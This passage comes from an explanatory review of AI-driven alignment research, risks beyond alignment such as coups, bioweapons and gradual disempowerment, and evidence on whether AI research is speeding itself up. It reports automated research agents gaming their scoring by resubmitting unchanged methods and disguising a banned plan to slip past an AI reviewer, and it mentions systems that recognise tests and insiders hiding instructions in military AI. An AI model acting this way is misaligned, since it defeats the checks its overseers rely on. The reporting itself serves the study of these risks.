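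The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. When other agents started from the researchers' ideas, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

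The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scoring also gave zero to any method that failed to improve even one of several tests, which is harsh on someone with a single try. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest, and conclude that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each in usage fees cost roughly $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

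Another experiment came closer to having one generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that model had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. But the score covered only those ten failures. The two models were also close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could align a much more capable successor.

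Some of the automated researchers cheated too. Chen and colleagues caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

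### Why problems with checkable answers may come first

Chen and colleagues chose failures for which researchers had already built tests. Much alignment research has no such tests, and people have to judge which problems matter and which ideas might work.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this kind of judgement. They had experienced researchers score AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the gap in scores between the two proposals was large. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

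With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, and almost all the models performed about as well as chance. The experts are an imperfect standard, since their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, matching the experts on 69% of 74 such pairs, which implies it matched them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers its question when both answer the same one, but think future models could match the experts.

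*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness in research more generally. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in the same area in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind comparisons, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, so a reader in a hurry could easily mistake a weak proposal for a good one.

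Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute explain why this matters for alignment. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for correct answers and let it practise on huge numbers of problems. Much of the work on making AI more capable is similar, because a researcher can change the training, measure the new model's score and try again. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed system would do serious harm if it could, and nobody can safely test that directly. They have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests show.

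On fuzzy tasks, people can train a model only towards answers that look right to them, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system deliberately sabotaged the research. Developers might end up with a convincing safety assessment for a system that was not safe.

Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine, because the tests may fail for the same reason. Suppose each of five tests would miss a misaligned system 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all fail for the same reason, for example because the system recognises that it is in a test, all five would miss it 20% of the time. AI systems that do research and have the same training are likely to share blind spots, so their results may be less independent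 than they look.

Science usually recovers from bad judgement through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to use a misaligned system to help assess its successor. If each new generation had a 5% chance of being misaligned without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40%. An intelligence explosion could produce those ten generations in quick succession, leaving little time to find the error.

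Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI better at fuzzy tasks. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgement into smaller parts that people can supervise. Neither method is ready. Chen and colleagues suggest making more of the work checkable, for example by having AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They expect slower progress on harder failures, because some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each experiment on those would take far longer than 30 minutes.

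Alignment research could therefore speed up greatly and still fall behind AI capabilities. Suppose it needs ten more years at today's pace, half of it on checkable problems, and AI makes both that half and all capabilities work ten times faster. The alignment work would then take five and a half years, during which capabilities would advance by 55 years at today's pace. Finishing the checkable half instantly would save only another six months. If the checkable half were still ten times faster, tripling the speed of the other half would cut the total to just over two years.

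## The case that alignment would not be enough

An aligned AI system does what its developers and users intend, but they may intend harm, or choose badly because they have too little time. Many people who expect superintelligence still think that people will permanently lose control if alignment fails, and that superintelligent systems will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view "all or nothing" and argue against it. They expect fast progress to bring many "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects how good present and future lives are. These include a takeover by misaligned AI, but also new weapons, coups, the treatment of digital minds and a scramble for resources in space.

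### Less time for each decision

Faster research would leave people less time for each decision, and they would not think or negotiate any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear warheads. They took about five days to settle on a naval blockade, which would be twelve hours at ten times the pace.

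The example is a little misleading, because faster research does not by itself shorten a crisis. Leaders have less time to decide when weapons or opponents act faster, as happened when missiles took over from bombers. Faster research would more reliably make crises more frequent. The compressed century has more than one nuclear close call a year, so leaders might still get two weeks for each crisis but have to deal with several other emergencies at the same time.

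### Weapons that spread faster than defences

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Faster vaccine design might therefore not help much. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in about two days in January 2020, so instant design would have saved only about two days. Trials and approval took until December, and a year later only about half the world's people had received a full course of any COVID vaccine. AI might also shorten trials and improve factories, but an unchecked virus whose cases doubled every three days would go from 1,000 infections to a billion in two months.

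Aligning an AI with its user does not protect against a user who wants to make a pathogen. The order in which abilities and safeguards arrive also matters, because AI that is good at biology could become available before developers have reliable ways to stop people misusing it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about several other weapons. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth, and a drone swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against. An industrial explosion could also multiply existing weapons. They think a nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's nuclear arsenals, but would be much more likely if those arsenals grew by orders of magnitude.

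Defensive technology can also lead to war. A country with effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival that learned such a system was being built might strike before it was finished.

Even peaceful growth could eventually do great damage. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That would be about 5,000 times as much energy as people produce now, and production that doubled every 2.5 years would reach that level in about 31 years.

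Some defences do not depend on knowing the threat in advance. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor for new pathogens and install germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors. These measures protect against many diseases, but they take years of physical work, much of which would therefore have to happen before AI made the threat urgent.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to shoot protesters or may change sides. If machines did this work and reliably obeyed whoever commanded them, that check would disappear, so better alignment would make it easier to seize power.

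MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could turn lawful control of an automated army into permanent rule. An insider could hide instructions in military AI before the army deployed it. During an industrial explosion, a leading company might even build a force of its own. They expect this danger to arise earlier than an AI takeover, because AI would need less ability to help people who already have power than to overcome everyone by itself.

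Chan and colleagues argue that courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain an actor only while it cannot vastly outthink them. A group with secret access to a much better AI system could use it to persuade key decision-makers, or to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might attack first.

Fast growth makes small leads matter more. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one a year behind the other. If both economies grow by 2% a year, the leader's economy is 2% larger. If both double every year, it is twice as large, and if growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. The follower could narrow the gap by copying the leader's technology. Nuclear weapons might also let a much weaker country protect itself, at least until someone built an effective missile defence.

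A regime that took power this way might last much longer than earlier dictatorships. Human supporters grow old and change their minds, but a government could copy the same loyal AI indefinitely and use it to search surveillance data for opponents.

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups, but they would have to decide when it should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. A system that refuses only when it is certain could be tricked into carrying out an unconstitutional order, while one that refuses too readily could paralyse a lawful government. A rule against helping with coups also gives no protection against a developer who secretly removes it.

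### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved in small steps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
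2. AI becomes cheaper or better at that work, and competition pushes firms and states to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. People who earn less also have less influence as customers.
4. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of the income can spend some of it on lobbying for laws that favour them.
5. In the end, people may be unable to regain their influence.

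Each AI system in this scenario could be aligned with its owner. Firms might still replace their staff only because their competitors had, and together they could produce a result that no owner wanted.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that does not need to tax its people's work can more easily ignore them. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes have recently supplied more than 80% of federal revenue, so a fall in wages would change whose prosperity the government depends on. Norway, an encouraging exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive such a change.

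Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to explain how absolute disempowerment could happen. In the model, AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them, and if it can outbid them for land and energy, people end up with less than they had. Laws would prevent this if they still bound AI, but the outcome would then depend on whether those enforcing the laws were aligned with people.

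People might start to lose influence well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

One objection is that people would own the AI, so all the profits would flow back to them and leave them more empowered than ever. The podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested this to David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud has compared people's position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Ownership is also very unequal, and people without shares would depend on governments to redistribute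 the profits.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume people will never challenge the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks why people could not respond to problems as they emerged. It guesses that such an outcome is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

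People often hand over decisions and take them back when they are dissatisfied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People would probably protest long before then, as critics argue, but automation would weaken strikes, mutinies and tax revolts, which work because employers or governments depend on the people taking part. People could still vote and sue, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether they did so while officials still had to comply.

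### Early decisions that are hard to reverse

Some decisions could last because they create groups with the power and motive to defend them. Decisions about the legal status of digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences of their own, could be among them. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and commercial pressures would make it harder to find out. Customers may want an AI companion that seems to have feelings, while the owners of AI workers would prefer systems that deny having any.

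Society could give digital minds too few rights or too many. If digital minds can suffer and the law treats them as property, companies could create vast numbers of them in terrible conditions, and whole industries would then have reason to oppose reform. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the factory farming of chickens. But if every copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections, and could then vote against any attempt to take their rights away. More limited rights, such as the right to own property, might let AI systems pursue their goals openly and so make them less likely to seize power.

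*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies called "A-corps", through which AI agents could hold assets and bear legal liability. It acknowledges the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. It replies that people would still vote and regulate AI, and that the gains could fund something like a basic income. This works only as long as votes remain effective, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

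Claims on space could also last. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that captured a millionth of that output would have over 2,000 times as much sunlight as falls on Earth. It could come to dominate every other country without attacking any of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to settle them might keep them indefinitely.

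All this depends on self-replicating machines that nobody has built, and a claim to an asteroid matters only if the claimant can reach it. But rules made early can last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed since 1967, and it leaves unclear who may own resources mined there.

### Which problems can wait

If aligned superintelligence arrived soon, it could make much of today's work on these problems pointless. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether a problem will arise before superintelligence can help with it, and whether the chance to act will pass before then. If the answer to both is no, people can usually leave the problem until later.

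Most work on inventing drugs without advanced AI can wait. Early discoveries help people who would otherwise fall ill before better AI arrives, but AI can later find the drugs that chemists miss today. A big increase in drug research without advanced AI would therefore soon make little difference.

Preventing a seizure of power cannot wait until superintelligence exists, because someone could use much less capable AI to take over a government. If superintelligence came afterwards, the new rulers would control it, and the more closely it was aligned with them, the less it would help anyone remove them.

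The chance to prevent a seizure of power may end even earlier. As long as nobody knows who will lead in AI, most people have reason to support limits on whoever does. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power and benefits if it won the race. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources could be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting all of them, since that share would provide most of what it wanted. Once a country had won, it would have no reason to make such a deal.

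The winner would have just as little reason to keep a promise it had already made, so the deal would be worth something only if the loser could still enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, though they think AI could help.

People can sometimes postpone a problem until superintelligent AI can help solve it. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they can ask superintelligent advisers how to divide them. But deciding what to postpone requires guessing the order in which technologies will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people develop expertise. If nanotechnology came early, that advice would leave the world badly prepared.

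### Advisers, defences and wide access

AI could also do much of the thinking that people would have no time for. In the 20 minutes President Kennedy gets in the compressed crisis, an AI adviser might do months of staff work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve human reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. AI negotiators could also exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest.

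A leader would still have to understand good advice and be willing to follow it. Officials often choose advisers for loyalty, and might choose AI that flatters them. If they had no time to check the advice, they might have to let AI decide. That could lead to better decisions, but they would give up some of the human control that advisers were supposed to support.

Defence may keep up in some fields. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence in cybersecurity are both largely digital, so AI could speed them up together. They add that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could even make the world more stable. This offers little reassurance about biology, where one successful attack could be enough and defence depends on factories and clinics.

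Wide access to AI would make it harder for one group to outthink everyone else, but it would also give more people the means to do harm. If 1,000 groups had AI that could design a pandemic virus, and each had a 0.1% chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 63%. Restricting the AI to one group would greatly reduce this risk, but would give that group a dangerous amount of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access to superintelligent advice while withholding dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons. A company can try to do this when it runs the model on its own computers, but it has much less control once people can download the model and retrain it.

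### Whether an intelligence explosion is the right focus

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says he is increasingly sceptical that the debate about AI safety has the right focus. Almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon rapidly improve itself, and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion.

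Much of the case that alignment is not enough does not require an intelligence explosion, which supports Smith's view. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough at biology, however long it took to build. People could lose influence to AI that improves gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, and even that does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

But an intelligence explosion would still leave less time to prepare. Suppose a country needs five years to install germ-killing lights in its buildings, and AI that could design a pandemic virus is eight years away at the current pace. The lights would be ready three years before the AI. If AI progress became four times as fast, the AI would arrive in two years, and the lights would not be ready for another three.

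## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

How long people have to prepare depends on whether better AI keeps making AI research faster. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and check on training, so each model helps to build the next. This feedback alone does not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips also run better chip-design tools, yet chip makers still needed many more researchers to keep progress steady. AI could be different because a company might eventually have AI do all of its AI research.

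Most analyses cover only software. A company can run a better algorithm on its existing computers almost immediately, but making better chips usually requires new factories, which take years to build.

### When the loop speeds up

In the idea production function, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, S, rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

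growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two:

r = λ ÷ β

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. At r = 1.5, a doubling of research brings one and a half doublings of efficiency, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. At r = 0.7, the efficiency gain is smaller and the next doubling takes longer.

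In this example, the first doubling takes a year and β is 1:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Progress reaches that point even with r at 0.7, but it takes a generation.

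The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply also depends on β. With r at 1.5 but β at 0.2 instead of 1, each doubling would take 93% as long as the one before, and the tenth would still take more than six months.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues cite, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1. An earlier estimate from computer chess was 0.83.

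Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, to estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With these values of λ and β, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or around 17 months.

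This calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress and that r stays the same while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. It also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when AI first replaces human researchers.

An average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, although duplicated work should make output less than double. This may be because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimate includes some of the effect of faster computing. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving r unchanged makes a fairly small difference, with progress becoming ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

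A wrong value of r would matter much more, and Chan and colleagues explain why it could be too high or too low. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, r might therefore be lower than past data suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, and that count depends on where one draws the field's boundary.

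The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires the intelligence of AI systems to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that its defenders have given too little evidence for such a strong assumption. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. Thorstad adds that performance often grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength.

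Estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so that part of the objection is mainly a question of measurement. The point about performance is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort rises in proportion to A, and call this "potentially questionable" when A stands for more capable systems rather than more copies. Their average values give an r of about 1.39. If doubling A raised effective research effort by only 62%, r would fall to 0.97 and progress would gradually slow. The assumption could also understate the effect of better systems. One brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could, so a more capable system might raise research effort more than proportionally.

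### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If a company added millions of AI researchers but no computers for experiments, most of the new researchers might have little to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can make up for missing experiments. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from how far each company shifted from one to the other as prices changed.

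Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computers. An intelligence explosion is then possible if r is above 1. But researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the largest models, because what works in a small model may fail in a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size, the elasticity was about zero. Extra thinking then achieves almost nothing without extra experiments, and a software-only explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

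The same history supports both answers because the largest models grew so fast. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. More efficient algorithms do not change this, because they cut the cost of the experiments and of the largest training runs by the same proportion, and companies use the savings to train larger models.

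The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is one of the two things the second estimate is supposed to compare. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

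AI might also get around the obstacle. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If AI researchers learned to do this more reliably, they could replace each large experiment with many small ones. Their ability to extrapolate would have to keep improving, though, because the companies in the data already had a fixed ability to do so.

### Tasks that resist automation

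The weak-link argument also applies to AI research, where the tasks left to people may set the pace. According to Chan and colleagues, Tom Davidson and co-authors found in July 2026 that research could still accelerate explosively if the automation of both software and hardware research advanced fast enough. The human share of the work would have to shrink quickly, but it would not have to reach zero. Nobody has good data on which tasks would take longest to automate.

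Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this into two conditions that can be compared with recent trends. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. The usual formula merges the two, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

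An explosion requires returns above 1 both for making AI more efficient and for expanding the range of tasks it can do, because neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks slow everything down. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work.

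Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has doubled about 1.33 times a year, and the research staff of leading companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to observe because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of the work, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of what remains. If people still did half the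 work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Counting only the part of this progress that came from software, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the choice of ranges and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

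That makes the cost of running AI unusually important. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running costs fall tenfold a year, although one of their footnotes implies only about threefold. Measured against Tadepalli's figure for staff, a tenfold fall would give returns of about 2.7 and a threefold fall about 1.3. Part of the observed fall comes from cheaper chips, so the true returns for a loop based on software alone should be lower.

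Tadepalli's model covers only the thinking in AI research and leaves out computing power for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's less favourable answer is right, an explosion might not happen even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### Training time and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency doubles about every two weeks when progress is ten times as fast, so it would double six times during a three-month training run. Progress could not continue at that pace unless training runs became much shorter or most improvements worked without a new run. More efficient training reaches the same result in less time, and developers can keep improving a model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go.

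Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that growth towards a singularity requires the generation time to keep shrinking towards zero, however large the improvements become. He therefore expects any period of accelerating growth to end once developers cannot shorten the loop further.

A fixed generation time still allows enormous growth. If each generation takes three months and the successive gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, the system would be 1,024 times as good after a year, without a singularity. Growth is slower if the gain stays the same from one generation to the next. Doubling every three months would make a system 16 times as good after a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

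Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already rely less on such text for mathematics and coding, where a model can produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, because researchers can often test whether a change helped. It suits biology less, so AI might improve much faster at AI research than at the sciences people hope it will transform.

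### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The arguments so far rest on history from before AI did much of the research. The most detailed outside evidence on what has happened since is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

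METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

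The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

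The result depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest internal models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Test scores can also rise faster because of what developers choose to train models for. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed none. That measure gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

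METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The other obvious explanation is more computing power. In the estimate Tadepalli uses, computing power accounts for more than half of past growth in time horizons, and software for 46%. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. But a company can also buy more computers for experiments or for running AI researchers, which it could not do in a loop driven by software alone.

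Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that analysis is redacted too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so the redacted evidence was apparently strong enough to change their minds. That is a reason to take the conclusion seriously, though outsiders would still need to see the evidence to judge it properly.

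Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic called it plausible that the company had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

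### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from METR's result that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Better software requires labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments does not change, labour has to become four to nine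 times as productive, because software progress grows with the square root of labour productivity. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is a roughly tenfold increase in labour productivity.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are weak support for it. In a May survey on AI use, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

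Figures on code point to a smaller effect, at least for the spring. Anthropic said its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

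Cotra calculates that doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, while a tenfold gain would make it about 2.1 times as fast. Coding is only part of research, and Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October, so the two estimates may both be roughly right. But if the true productivity gain in October was still closer to twofold than tenfold, either AI accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR thinks or the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

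### What the companies report

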